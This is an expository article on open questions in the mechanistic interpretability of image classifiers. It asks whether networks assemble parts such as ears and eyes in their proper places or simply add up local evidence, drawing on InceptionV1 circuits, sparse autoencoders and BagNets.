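# How vision models combine local features into object classes such as cat or dog: open questions in mechanistic interpretability

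## How an image classifier reaches a class, and what is not yet understood

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a score, called a logit, for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest logit is the network's answer, and the logits can also be converted into probabilities. Much of the research on how classifiers work uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes, including tabby cat and Border collie. Programmers don't write the rules that lead from pixels to logits. Instead, training adjusts millions of weights until the network's answers fit the labels. The result is a long calculation that people can run but can't understand just by reading the weights.

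*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as the search for the method by which a model solves a whole class of problems, unlike older work on explanation, which looks for the reasons behind individual decisions.

The example throughout is a 224-by-224-pixel photograph of a cat facing the camera. A grid divides it into 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in total, each 16 by 16 pixels. The tip of an ear lies in a patch near the top, the eyes are some rows further down, and the whiskers run through several patches on either side of the nose. The patches contain pieces of nameable parts, such as ears and eyes, and local features, which are patterns confined to a small region (an edge, a bit of fur, a whisker) that some unit or direction in the network responds to. No patch contains the whole cat, yet the network returns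 a single high logit for "tabby cat".

### The cat in a convolutional network

A convolutional network processes the photograph with filters, which are small grids of weights, often 3 by 3, that slide over the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values under them and adds up the products. If the weights are positive on the left and negative on the right, the sum is large wherever a bright area has a dark area to its right, so the filter responds to vertical edges. The weights do not change as the filter moves, so it responds in the same way at the ear and at the paw. The resulting grid of sums is called a feature map. Each layer has many filters, which produce one map each, and the next layer's filters run over those maps instead of over pixels. A filter in that next layer can respond to two slanting edges that meet in a point, such as the tip of an ear.

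Each layer widens the receptive field, the region of the image that can influence a given unit. For a plain stack of layers, *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives its width as

r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁

where the sum runs over the layers, kₗ is the width of the filters in layer l, and s is the stride, the number of positions a filter moves at each step. Three layers of 3 by 3 filters with stride 1 give 7 pixels, less than half a patch. With stride 2 they give 15. The growth speeds up with depth: once four layers have each halved the resolution, every further 3 by 3 filter adds 2 × 16 = 32 pixels, and a handful of late layers is enough to span the whole cat.

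A unit's theoretical receptive field is an upper limit on the pixels that can influence it. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed that pixels' influence within the field follows a bell-shaped curve, and that only a fraction of the field has any real influence. A late unit centred on the ear may be connected to the whiskers but hardly depend on them.

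Units in different layers respond to different features. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a progression through the layers of GoogLeNet, a closely studied convolutional network, from edges to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects.

At the end the network has a coarse grid, 7 by 7 in a common design, with a vector of several hundred or more numbers at each position. Pooling merges these vectors into one, usually by averaging. A single linear layer then computes the logits, an arrangement in which, as *DD-CAM* (2026) notes, each unit contributes independently. If aₚ is the vector at position p, P the number of positions, and w and b the weights and the constant for "tabby cat", then

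logit = b + w · (1/P) Σ aₚ = b + (1/P) Σ (w · aₚ)

The last step is thus a plain average of one score per position. The vectors that go into this average may already depend on much of the cat, so the averaging step alone does not explain how the network combines ear and whiskers. Experiments are needed to determine whether the earlier layers have already combined them.

### The cat in a vision transformer

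Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, adapted the transformer, the architecture behind language models, to images without using filters of this kind. Their vision transformer takes the 196 patches as a sequence, much as a language model takes words. A single learned linear map turns the 768 numbers in each patch (16 × 16 pixels in three colours) into a vector called the patch token, which also has 768 entries in the Base model. The network adds a learned position vector to each token because nothing else in the sequence indicates which patches were adjacent. At the start of training, these position vectors contain no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the model has to learn any spatial relations it uses, such as ears sitting above eyes.

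The network also puts an extra vector at the front, the class token, which belongs to no patch and is the same for every photograph. The resulting 197 tokens pass through 12 blocks, each with two steps. The first, attention, is the only one in which tokens exchange information. The network computes a similarity score for every pair of tokens and normalises the scores so that each token's weights over all tokens, including itself, add up to one. It then gives each token a weighted sum of vectors computed from all the tokens. Because the weights add up to one, more weight on the patch with the ear leaves less for the rest. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) points out this competition. Each block runs several such calculations, called attention heads, side by side, each with its own learned parameters. The second step is a small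 two-layer network, the MLP, which works on every token separately.

Neither step replaces the token. Both add to it:

z′ = z + attention(z)
z″ = z′ + MLP(z′)

Each block adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream (leaving out a rescaling of the block's inputs). After the last block, a linear layer computes the logits from the class token alone. Some variants pool the patch tokens instead, much as convolutional networks pool features across image positions.

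After one attention step, the receptive field of a patch token covers the entire photograph, so the token's content no longer necessarily comes from its own position. Since each block only adds to the residual stream, information that the first layers added about a whisker could in principle stay there to the end, but a later block could also cancel it by adding its opposite.

### The tools, and why single neurons are poor guides

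Feature visualisation produces a picture of what activates a chosen unit. The researcher starts from random noise, computes how each pixel affects the unit, changes the pixels to raise its activity, and repeats. A single picture can mislead. The Distill article *Feature Visualization* (2017) shows a GoogLeNet unit whose picture looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. Generating several differing pictures for the same unit produced some without eyes, and the element common to all of them was fur texture. The real photographs that activated the unit included one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture. The unit mostly detected fur, which is a local feature, rather than a dog's head, which is a part.

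Other units don't fit a single description. The same article describes a unit that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and the usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. This is possible if only a few features are active at a time. A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. If the network gives each feature its own direction, several of these directions will have a component along any one neuron's axis, and that neuron will respond to all of the corresponding features.

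A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to recover the separate directions. It represents a layer's activity using a small fraction of the features in a large learned dictionary, then reconstructs the original activity from those features. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, released dictionaries of 49,152 features for layers of 768 dimensions. In CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, they found roughly 500 or more active features per patch, compared with 12 to 74 per word token in the language model GPT-2 Small. Describing one patch of the cat this way would therefore take a long list of features. Sharkey and colleagues point out a more basic limit, which is that the dictionary describes the activity before and after a computing step but not the step itself. Transcoders, a related tool, address the step. Photographs that strongly activate a feature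 also don't show that the feature affects the output, even if they look alike. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives this as a reason to intervene on features as well.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property, such as the presence of an ear, from a network's internal activity. A probe's success shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) trained probes that could often identify the class from inner layers with good accuracy, but the probes' scores for individual patch tokens did not significantly predict which tokens mattered to the model's decision.

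Ablation tests more directly whether a network uses a component or part of the image, by removing or neutralising it and seeing what changes. Vilas and colleagues set all attention between different patch tokens to zero in a transformer with 32-pixel patches. The share of patch tokens in the last block that had the correct class as their top score fell from 60.73% to 0.12%. Patch tokens evidently need information from one another before a class such as "cat" can be read from them. But removing all this attention also puts the network into a state that never occurred in training, so the size of the drop probably exaggerates the effect of normal exchange between patches.

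In activation patching, a gentler intervention, the researcher runs the network on two images, such as a cat and a dog, copies part of the internal activity from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. If it does, that part encodes a difference between the images that affects the classification.

The last tool, the logit lens, computes class scores at places where the network itself does not. It was introduced by researchers studying language models. The researcher takes a token from an intermediate layer and applies the final linear layer to it, as if it were the finished class token. Doing this for every patch gives a map of "cat" scores over the photograph, and repeating it at every layer shows how the scores change through the network. In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, Joseph (2024) applied the method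 to a picture of a cat sitting in a toilet. The top class was "cat" for patches on the cat and "toilet" for patches on the toilet, although the network was trained only on the class token's output. Earlier in the network, the cat scored as a dog, and "cat" became the top class only just before the tenth block.

Recent measurements cast doubt on how far such maps can be trusted. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) measured, for dozens of models, the share of images in which patches on the object scored higher for the correct class than patches on the background. The share was 98.4% in a standard transformer with 16-pixel patches, but only 1.4% in one version of DeiT, another family of transformer classifiers, and 2.0% in a CLIP model with 16-pixel patches. In the latter two models, the background of a cat image would usually score higher for "cat" than the cat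 itself, yet both models still classified images accurately.

They also proved that, for a small one-layer transformer on an artificial task, different weights can give exactly the same logits but produce an upright map, an inverted one or, in the limit, one with no contrast. An inverted map could arise if each patch token stored its evidence for "cat" with the sign reversed, and attention reversed the sign again while copying the evidence to the class token. The class token would then receive the correct total, but scores read directly from the patches would have the wrong sign. A score map can therefore suggest where to look, but it needs support from an intervention.

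### The two open questions

With these pieces in place it is possible to say exactly what is not understood.

One open question is how the network combines local features from different parts of an image into a single class logit. Each feature might add to the logit independently of the others, or its effect might depend on which other features are present and where they are.

The other question is whether a local feature, such as a whisker, remains in the later layers after they have used it, still tied to its place in the image and still able to affect the class. The late layers may instead hold only features of wider scope, such as "cat face" or "furry animal".

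Joseph included both in a list of open problems that she wrote with Neel Nanda in 2024. She started from an activation patching experiment in which a change at a single attention head switched a model's answer from tabby cat to Border collie. Finding one influential head is far from explaining how the model tells cats from dogs, so the list includes the problem of finding the complete circuit. In the strict sense used here, a circuit is a set of features together with the connections through which they produce a later feature or a class. For the example photograph, it would have to run from the edges of the ear and the whiskers to the logit.

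Under the heading "advanced investigations", Joseph asks how local information in the patches reaches the class token, and whether this process can be broken down into circuits. Joseph also asks why patch tokens in CLIP's upper layers hold global information, and how the network computes it from local patches. These questions bear on whether local features survive into the late layers. If the token at the ear's position ends up describing the whole scene, it may no longer represent the ear, or it may represent both.

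Some patch tokens develop exceptionally large norms, and *Beyond Semantics* (2026) notes that researchers associate these tokens with gathering global information. Joseph and colleagues found that in CLIP's deeper layers, the class token uses more of its dictionary features and the patch tokens use fewer of theirs. They interpret this as information moving from the patches to the class token. This is indirect evidence, because the count measures how many features are in use at each layer, not what passes between tokens.

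Nanda had already published a list of open problems on image models, *200 COP in MI* (short for "concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability"). The list grew out of work on convolutional networks, where the outstanding success was a curve-detecting circuit of about 50,000 weights. Researchers understood the circuit well enough to write its weights by hand and recover most of the original performance. But a curve is a local feature, and many layers separate it from an object class. Nanda's problems include polysemantic neurons, whether activation patching works on GoogLeNet at all, and which techniques carry over to vision transformers. He warned that image models were not his field and that he might have missed important problems.

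Progress has been slower than in language models. Joseph and colleagues blame a lack of shared tools and pretrained dictionaries, which their own software was meant to supply. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the models themselves, in which patches are continuous pieces of image rather than symbols, every token can exchange information with every other, and the relevant computations are hard to match to meaningful units. The organisers of a 2025 workshop at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, called mechanistic interpretability underused in their field. The 2026 edition, *How Do Vision Models Work*, still listed a systematic understanding of these models as a central challenge, and *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes mechanistic work on vision transformers as "still emerging".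 *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), among others, presents circuits for individual classes, but how much of the path from image to class these circuits cover is a separate question.

### Which parts, how, and where

Which parts of an image matter, how the network combines them, and where in the network it does so are separate questions, and much confusion comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to another. The most familiar kind of evidence, a heat map over the photograph, helps answer only the first.

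Invented numbers make the difference plain. Let the cat's logit be 10. With the ears covered it falls to 7, and with the whiskers covered to 8. A heat map made from these results would mark the ears strongly and the whiskers somewhat less. To learn how the two combine, one has to cover both at once. If the logit drops to 5, the losses of 3 and 2 have simply added up. If it stays at 7, the whiskers counted only in the company of ears. The quantity to measure is the interaction,

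L(both visible) − L(ears covered) − L(whiskers covered) + L(both covered)

which is 0 in the additive case (10 − 7 − 8 + 5) and 2 in the other (10 − 7 − 8 + 7). The heat map is the same for both.

Measuring an interaction between two features does not show where in the network they are combined. If whiskers count toward "cat" only when ears are also present, a convolutional network could be combining them in a filter whose receptive field spans both. In a transformer, the ear's patch token could take in information from the whisker's token, or an MLP acting on the class token could combine the features later, after that token has collected information from each separately. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires ablation or patching inside the network, layer by layer.

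Researchers disagree about how an image classifier combines local features and whether those features survive to its last layers. One view of combination is that the network assembles parts in their proper places, so that an ear counts for more above an eye than below it. Another is that it adds up local evidence regardless of where it appears in the image. A third view, which applies to transformers, is that attention first shares information about the whole object among the patches, so that the class token collects from tokens that no longer describe only their own patch. As for survival, some researchers think late layers replace local features with abstractions, while others think the network carries local features through to its last layers, where they still contribute to the class.

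## The view that parts are assembled in their proper places

On one long-standing view, a convolutional network's decision is configural, meaning that it depends on the arrangement of an object's parts as well as on their presence. For a cat, the arrangement includes ears above the eyes and whiskers on either side of the nose. On this view, early layers detect edges and curves, later filters respond to the curves and textures that make up an ear or an eye, and still later ones respond to ears and eyes in the right relative positions.

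### Roots in theories of human vision

In 1987 the psychologist Irving Biederman proposed that people recognise an object by breaking it down into simple solids such as cylinders, bricks and cones, which he called geons. His theory needs fewer than 40 of them, because most of the variety comes from relations between them, such as "on top of" and "end to end". A sphere above a cone is an ice cream cone. *Interpreting the orientation of objects*, a cross-disciplinary review, groups the theory with David Marr's. In both, people recognise an object by features and relations that stay the same when the viewpoint changes.

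Yuille and Mottaghi (2013), in *Complexity of Representation and Inference in Compositional Models with Part Sharing*, put the idea into mathematical form. Their simplest example is the letters T and L, which consist of the same two parts, a horizontal bar H and a vertical bar V. The model of each letter is a triple:

T = (H, V, λ_T)
L = (H, V, λ_L)

Here λ gives the average displacement between the bars and the spread around it. The two letters differ only in λ. The position of the whole letter is the average of the bars' positions, so the upper level represents only a rough location and the level below represents the details. Objects can also share parts. For example, one leg detector can work for cows, horses and yaks. Yuille and Mottaghi proved that under some conditions such sharing allows a search over exponentially many objects in time that grows only linearly with the number of levels.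 This gives designers a reason to build a hierarchy of parts, but it doesn't show that training produces one.

The evidence from human vision is more direct. In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) cropped photographs or lowered their resolution step by step until most people could no longer name the object. They were looking for minimal images, which people can still recognise but can't if the image is made even slightly smaller or blurrier. Recognition drops steeply at that point, from 93% to 3% in one pair that Ullman shows in *Minimal Images Class*. Object classes had an average of 16.9 minimal images each, so people evidently don't need the layout of the whole object, though they seem to need nearly everything within each small region.

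Ullman and colleagues did not find the same sensitivity in computer vision models. According to *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, the average drop in recognition was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the models. Ullman and colleagues concluded that the models could not explain people's sensitivity to precise configurations of features. But the crops were the ones at which people fail, which may have made the models look less sensitive than they are. A follow-up study instead used an exhaustive machine search to find the crops at which recognition is fragile.

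The same group later tested which relations between parts matter. In *Structured learning and detailed interpretation of minimal object images*, Ben-Yosef, Assif and Ullman (2017) built a model that locates the parts within a minimal image, such as the eye and the outline of a horse's head. Using only the parts' appearance and relative location, the model reached an average accuracy of 0.48. Adding relations such as parallel contours, or a point contained in a region, raised this to 0.62, while agreement between human annotators was 0.78. In *A model for full local image interpretation*, Ben-Yosef, Assif and colleagues (2021) found that a related model misplaced 29 parts in ten images with the simpler relations and 6 with the full set. A convolutional filter encodes displacements between parts more directly than other relations, but the group concluded that displacements are not enough for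 a reliable interpretation.

### How filter weights encode position

Suppose an earlier layer has produced two feature maps. One has a 1 wherever the layer detected an ear, the other has a 1 wherever it detected an eye, and all other entries are 0. A 3 by 3 filter in the next layer has nine weights for each map, for example these:

| | Weights on the ear map | Weights on the eye map |
|---|---|---|
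| Top row | +1 +1 +1 | −1 −1 −1 |
| Middle row | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| Bottom row | −1 −1 −1 | +1 +1 +1 |

When the filter is centred on the cat's face, the ears fall in the two top corners and the eyes in the two bottom corners. Each ear and each eye contributes 1, so the sum is 4. If the ears and eyes are swapped, each contributes −1 and the sum is −4.

The network then adds a constant, here −3, and applies ReLU, which replaces any negative result with 0. The cat scores 4 − 3 = 1 and the swapped face scores 0. Ears without eyes, or eyes without ears, give 2 − 3 = −1, which also becomes 0. By the formula given earlier, the interaction between ears and eyes is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

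The constant and the ReLU also let an arrangement affect the class even though the network later averages over all positions. Without them, the filter's outputs for both faces would average to zero (ignoring effects at the image border), because the weights on each map add up to zero. With them, the output for the cat is 1 at one position, while the output for the swapped face is 0 everywhere, including where the filter covers only part of the face. On a 7 by 7 grid, the averages are 1/49 and 0. Pooling discards the location of the face but keeps the information that ears were above eyes somewhere.

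Filters in a trained network receive hundreds of maps, and their weights are far less tidy. Still, the Distill article *Visualizing Weights* describes a similar pattern in InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. In networks that end with average pooling, the weights of the last few layers form horizontal bands. Weights that vary between rows but hardly within them, like those in the table, distinguish above from below and largely ignore left and right. The bands therefore fit the idea that late filters respond to vertical arrangement.

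### The dog-head circuit

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) makes the best-known case for the view, using circuits read directly from the weights of InceptionV1. Its first example is curve detectors. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a later, more refined one in the same orientation, and the positive weights in the grid trace the shape of the curve. The weights from early detectors for the opposite orientation are negative along the same line. The later neuron therefore responds to short pieces of curve in the right places, much as the filter in the table responds to ears and eyes.

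They then read the weights between neurons for dogs in the same way. ImageNet includes about a hundred breeds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many neurons that respond to dogs and their parts. The dog-head circuit spans four layers, from mixed3b to mixed4c. (The "mixed" layers, which run in order of depth from mixed3a to mixed5b, each apply filters of several sizes side by side.)

Over three of these layers, the network has two mirrored paths, one detecting heads that face left and the other heads that face right. The paths inhibit each other at every step, which can turn a moderate preference for one direction into a clear one. Suppose, for illustration, that a photograph gives 5 units of evidence for a left-facing head and 1 for a right-facing head, and each path subtracts the other's evidence from its own. After the ReLU, the left path has 4 units and the right path has 0.

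Within each path, some neurons respond to a head joined to a neck. If a dog faces left, its neck is to the right of its head. The weights reflect this, so a head excites these neurons only when it is on the correct side of the neck.

Later neurons take positive input from both paths, so they respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". The region where a left-facing head excites such a neuron extends from the centre in one direction, and the region for a right-facing head extends in another, so the snouts end up at about the same point. Because the two paths inhibit each other, the circuit also behaves somewhat like an exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. If each side had 5 units of evidence, the subtraction in the example would leave both at 0.

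The circuit supports the view because it has separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing heads, although the network could have used a simpler method. A neuron that responds to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement would respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training produced the more elaborate solution. They also noted more direct connections, through which parts of a head influence the later head detectors without passing through the left or right path. Some of the response to a dog may therefore come from the simpler method.

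It is also uncertain whether the neurons detect heads. In slides for the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) raised this question about a neuron in mixed4b. The photographs that activated it all contained dogs' heads, but they might also have activated a snout detector with a large receptive field, or a detector for a kind of fur found only on heads. Feature visualisation produced a picture that combined a snout, eyes and fur in an overall structure, which is evidence that the neuron detects heads. The head detector described in *Zoom In* responds to heads in any pose, and its feature visualisation has an impossible geometry. A neuron that combines several views could well produce such a picture, but so could one that tolerates misplaced parts.

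Olah's slides also report that when the team removed the detector for a right-facing head with neck, the network misclassified animals facing right. This suggests that the circuit affects the network's classifications, and does so for the direction its weights had suggested. However, the result is only one line in a talk, so it is weaker evidence than a full experiment with error rates and controls. It also does not show whether the network would reject a dog whose parts were in the wrong places, which could be tested with rearranged images.

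### The car detector and superposition

A neuron in mixed4c detects cars. Its weights are positive for windows at the top of its filter and for wheels at the bottom, so the circuit has the same structure as the ears-above-eyes filter. Olah and colleagues found that the next layer, mixed4d, spread the car feature over several neurons, most of which seemed to be mainly dog detectors. They had expected that layer to contain another, more refined car detector.

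This case of superposition is unusually informative because the network already had a neuron for cars alone and then mixed its output with other features. The mixing therefore can't be explained by an inability to separate the computations that detect different objects, though that might explain why some other neurons respond to unrelated objects. Olah and colleagues suggest that the mixing saves neurons for more important tasks.

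A small example shows how the network can still tell cars from dogs. Suppose three neurons each respond to a different kind of dog, and a car activates all three with strength 1. A dog usually activates only one of them. A later filter that adds up the three and subtracts 2 gives 3 − 2 = 1 for the car and, after the ReLU, 0 for the dog. The method fails if a photograph shows three kinds of dog at once, but such photographs are rare. In general, it works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

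The car circuit supports the view that parts are assembled in place up to mixed4c, but is harder to reconcile with it beyond that layer. The weights into the car neuron are easy to interpret, but a weight from one of the dog neurons in mixed4d may carry evidence about dogs, cars or both. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. The neuron mentioned earlier that responds to both cats and cars is in mixed4e. Feature visualisation of it showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common property that would explain the combination. Even if earlier layers assemble the cat's face correctly, this neuron's activity alone doesn't distinguish the face from a car.

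### What the weights can prove

Olah and colleagues chose the dog-head circuit because they found it particularly interesting, so it may not be typical of how InceptionV1 handles objects. According to Olah's slides, the team understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. Coverage was about 80% in the early layers, so it was much lower in the layers where parts would become objects. The team had seen curve detectors and a few other low-level features recur in several architectures, but called even this evidence anecdotal.

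If the ear detector at the top of the filter becomes more active and nothing else changes, the input to the next neuron rises by exactly the weight times the increase. But the weight doesn't measure how active the ear detector is on real photographs, which can determine whether the arrangement matters. In the earlier example, suppose each ear activates its detector at a strength of 2 instead of 1. With the same weights and constant, ears alone then give 4 − 3 = 1, the same output that the whole face gave before, so the neuron no longer needs both ears and eyes.

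The weights shown in *Zoom In* are also slightly simplified. Many of them combine two successive filters into one and leave out the ReLU between them. A long tail of smaller weights also remains unexplained. Each may hardly matter alone, but together they could have a considerable effect.

Olah and colleagues accept that such claims need testing. They argue that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. The hand-written curve circuit, which spanned hundreds of neurons across five layers, met a demanding version of this standard. The dog-head and car circuits have had no comparable test. In *200 COP in MI*, Nanda listed hand-coding any other circuit as an open problem and recommended starting with more early neurons, which detect much simpler features than a head.

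### What later work adds

Sparse autoencoders let researchers return to InceptionV1 and separate the features that its neurons mix. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained them on the first five layers. Olah and colleagues had described the curve-detecting neurons as covering the full range of orientations, but Gorton found no neuron for certain orientations. The autoencoders learned curve features that filled several of these gaps. A search through single neurons had missed these features because they are represented by combinations of neurons.

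Gorton also decomposed a neuron in mixed3b that responds to curves in two very different orientations. It split mainly into two single-curve features and one double-curve feature. When Gorton trained further autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features, the double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features grew, which suggests that the double-curve feature was mostly an artefact of incomplete separation. Another neuron, which responds to boundaries with fur on one side, split into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur. Gorton presents these results as examples from a very early report. They strengthen the evidence for the lower part of the hierarchy but do not go beyond mixed3b, where the dog-head circuit begins.

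*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) covered the next five layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. In mixed4b, the dictionaries contained features for animals facing left and for animals facing right. Both led to a single animal feature in mixed4c, which led to features in mixed4d for dogs with fluffy white fur and for dogs' legs. This pattern of two directional features feeding one general feature looks much like the union in *Zoom In*, but it was found without relying on single neurons.

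The resemblance has limits. Bozoukov describes the mixed4c feature as a detector for animal faces in one passage and for animals near the bottom of the image in another. To find the connections, he removed the activity most closely related to a feature, found the position in the next layer where activity changed most, and matched the activity there to the most similar feature. This shows that one feature influences another, but not whether the influence depends on the relative positions of the parts. Bozoukov also mentions a preliminary study in which Gorton found a circuit between mixed5a and mixed5b, near the end of the network.

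Other networks also show something like the union. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* describes units in the fully connected layers that respond similarly to the left and right profiles of a face. By itself, this is weak support for the view, because a neuron that ignores the arrangement of parts would do the same. The evidence from InceptionV1 is stronger because that network has separate left and right detectors before the union.

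*Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2025) found a union over sizes instead of directions. ResNet18 is a convolutional network with a residual stream, so each block adds its output to its input. In some channels, the block's input responded best to a small version of a pattern and its output to a larger version. Their sum responded about equally to both. Around 18% of the channels in each of two blocks met Longon's criteria for this.

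Longon then replaced the activity of these channels with its average and measured accuracy on photographs enlarged by various amounts. Relative to the drop on normal photographs, accuracy dropped more on enlarged ones than when he did the same to randomly chosen channels. The difference was small but appeared at every enlargement tested. The patterns were mostly cylinders, curves and spotted textures, so the experiment supports union over cases as a general method but does not show how a network assembles an object.

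Automatic methods have made it easier to trace a feature through many layers, but they don't necessarily look for arrangements of parts. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) extracts a separate circuit for each concept in an image, and found 17 for a photograph of a scoreboard, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock. Another of its circuits begins with broad blue tones, passes through blue scales and textured blue surfaces, and ends with blue patterns on decorative objects. Each step narrows down a single pattern, whereas the dog-head circuit joins different parts on the correct sides of one another. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, from June 2026, applies a dictionary only to the final stage of a ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional design. Such a dictionary can list features that resemble parts of an aircraft, but it contains none of the earlier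 weights that would show whether the network's response depends on the positions of those parts.

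## The view that local evidence is simply added up

A network may be able to recognize a cat without checking whether the ears are above the eyes. On this view, each small region of a photograph counts for or against "cat" by itself, and the network adds up the scores regardless of where the regions are. Tabby fur, a slit pupil and a few whiskers would then be enough for the network to classify the picture as a cat, even if they were scattered over it.

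The most successful image classifiers before deep learning added up local evidence. Researchers called them bag-of-features models, after the bag-of-words method, which classifies documents by how often each word occurs and ignores word order. A bag-of-features model has a vocabulary of "visual words", each standing for a cluster of similar local features. It counts how often each visual word occurs in an image and passes the counts to a classifier. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) reports that such models had the right class among their five highest scores for up to 75% of ImageNet images.

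### Why average pooling produces a sum

When a network ends with average pooling and a linear layer, the logit for "cat" is an average of one score per position, as in the derivation earlier. With the constant b moved inside the average, the formula becomes

logit = (1/P) Σ (w · aₚ + b) = (1/P) Σ sₚ

Here sₚ is the position's own cat score. It equals the logit the network would give if every position had the vector aₚ. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) used such scores to map the regions that count towards a chosen class. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, computes the scores for all classes at once, so each position gets its own top class. The equality is exact only if everything after the pooling is linear.

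Take a grid of four positions with these invented cat scores:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | ear, 6 | eye, 9 |
| Bottom | whiskers, 7 | carpet, −2 |

The cat logit is (6 + 9 + 7 − 2)/4 = 5. If the same positions have an average dog score of 3, the network classifies the image as a cat. If the four vectors are shuffled so that the whiskers are at the top left and the ear is where the carpet was, the sum has the same four terms in a different order, and the cat logit is still 5.

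The interaction between any two positions is also zero. Replacing the ear's vector with one that scores 0 lowers the logit by 1.5, replacing the whiskers' vector in the same way lowers it by 1.75, and replacing both lowers it by the sum, 3.25.

Averaging can hide the evidence for a small object. If the cat class scores 20 at one of 49 positions and 0 at the others, its logit is about 0.4, and a class that scores 1 everywhere will beat it. Karjauv looked for such cases in ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. A ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, classified 7.2% of them correctly, but in 38.9% the correct class had the top score in at least one position. The second figure is inflated because the correct class could come first by chance at any of many positions.

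### BagNets

Average pooling doesn't limit how much of the photograph each vector depends on. BagNets do have such a limit, because Brendel and Bethge built them to find out how well a classifier can do with small regions alone. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its 3 by 3 filters replaced by 1 by 1 filters, which don't widen the receptive field. Brendel and Bethge made three versions, with receptive fields of 9, 17 and 33 pixels, by keeping different numbers of 3 by 3 filters.

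A BagNet turns each of these windows into a vector of 2,048 numbers, and a linear layer uses that vector to compute a score for every class. The cat scores, arranged by position, form an evidence map, and their average is the cat logit. Pixels outside a window cannot affect its score, so the map shows exactly how much each window contributed to the logit.

A 9-pixel window contains less than 0.2% of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, and a 33-pixel window about 2%. On the example photograph, the larger window is about two patches wide, which is enough to contain an eye but not the whole face. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) reports ImageNet accuracies of 41.38%, 55.08% and 61.28% for the three BagNets. Guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. Brendel and Bethge also measured how often the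 correct class was among the five highest scores. The 17-pixel version reached 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, the landmark convolutional network of 2012, and the 33-pixel version reached 87.6%.

The evidence maps help explain how such small windows can be enough. For animals, much of the evidence came from eyes and legs. The model recognized flamingos by their beaks, which also led it to confuse them with storks. The strongest windows for the tench, a large fish, often showed human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. The model classified one photograph of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple because the edges of some cucumber pieces looked like the edge of an apple.

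Brendel and Bethge also replaced each score in the 33-pixel BagNet's maps with 1 if it was above a threshold and 0 otherwise, so the network did little more than count how many patches passed the threshold for each class. For some thresholds, top-five accuracy stayed within 3 to 4 percentage points of the original.

BagNets show that adding up local evidence can achieve fairly high accuracy on ImageNet, but an ordinary ResNet-50 does better. It reached 76.13% in tests by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, about 15 points more than the best BagNet. The difference could come from the arrangement of parts, or merely from local features wider than 33 pixels. BagNets can also use arrangement inside a window, where they are as non-linear as any other network, and a small cat's whole face may fit into 33 pixels. Doshi and colleagues found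 that BagNets do little better than chance at telling apart objects distinguished by the arrangement of larger pieces.

### How closely ordinary networks resembled BagNets

Brendel and Bethge compared BagNets with VGG-16, ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169, all standard networks at the time. VGG-16 was the most similar, and its logits had a correlation of 0.88 with those of the 33-pixel BagNet. However, two good classifiers could agree that closely while working in different ways.

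A more specific test used an algorithm to generate new images that matched the originals on certain statistics of hidden-layer activity but scattered the objects' parts. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled images hard to recognise. The method doesn't work for ResNets and DenseNets, for reasons that remain unclear, so the result may not extend to them.

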